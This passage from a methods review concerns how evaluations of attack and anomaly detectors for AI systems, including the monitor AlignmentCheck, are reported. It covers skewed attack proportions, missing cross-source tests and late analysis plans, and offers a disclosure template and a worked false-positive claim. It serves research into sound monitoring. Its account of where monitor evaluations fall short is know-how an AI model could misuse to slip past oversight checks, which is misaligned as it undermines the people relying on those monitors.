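Abbasi and colleagues' audit of eleven evaluations gives some idea of how common such gaps are, though the sample may not be representative because they found the studies through targeted searches up to September 2026. They used counts in the papers to calculate the share of attacks or other anomalies in each mixed test set, which ranged from 16 to 86 percent. The original researchers had disclosed these proportions, but none had varied them to see what happens when attacks are rarer.

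Six of the eleven studies did not test on data from a second source, and the other five did so only partially. In one study, the outside data contained only anomalies, so the test could measure recall but not false alarms. In another, the harmless sessions came from one benchmark and the attacks from a different one, so a detector could have scored well by recognising which benchmark a session came from. Testing on a second source matters because detectors that do well on one dataset can fail completely on another.

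Abbasi and colleagues also disclose that they finished the plan for testing detectors across benchmarks after they knew the results. They wrote a later plan after an independent reviewer had seen early versions of most analyses. They therefore describe most of their results as repeat runs that confirm earlier findings, not as tests of predictions.

The exception is the monitor AlignmentCheck, for which the researchers recorded a hash of their plan before running it, a code that would change if anyone edited the text. They also disclose that they later added one comparison because the detector they had planned to compare it with flagged nothing. No outside registry holds any of the plans. The abstract doesn't specify which plans came after the results, so readers have to check the methods section to learn which findings were predicted in advance.

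### A short disclosure template

Kaur argues that a test supports a claim about real use only if it has enough trials to detect a difference that matters, its inputs represent those in use, and there is evidence that good results extend beyond the items tested. The measured rate also depends on the attack procedure and the scoring rule, so a report should describe both.

A short template can cover these points, together with the changes and late plans that Canale and Soulis and Abbasi and colleagues disclosed:

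- Which version of the system did the researchers test, and with which settings?
- Who or what produced the inputs, the behaviour and the labels?
- What could the attacker see and do, and how many attempts were allowed?
- What counted as a success or a detection, and who or what judged it?
- How many cases were there, from how many independent sources, and how wide is the interval?
- What did the researchers change or plan after seeing results?
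- What evidence connects the test to real use, and what happened on data from another source?

Suppose an advertisement claimed that "BACGUARD almost never blocks legitimate users". A version that matches the evidence would be longer:

In its hybrid mode, BACGUARD blocked none of the 1,732 harmless requests that a program sent to three applications. If those requests were independent, the 95 percent upper bound on the false-positive rate for requests of this kind is 0.22 percent (Wilson interval). BACGUARD also blocked nothing in a 40-request session with an automated browser, even though that session used endpoints missing from the synthetic set. The tests included no production traffic.
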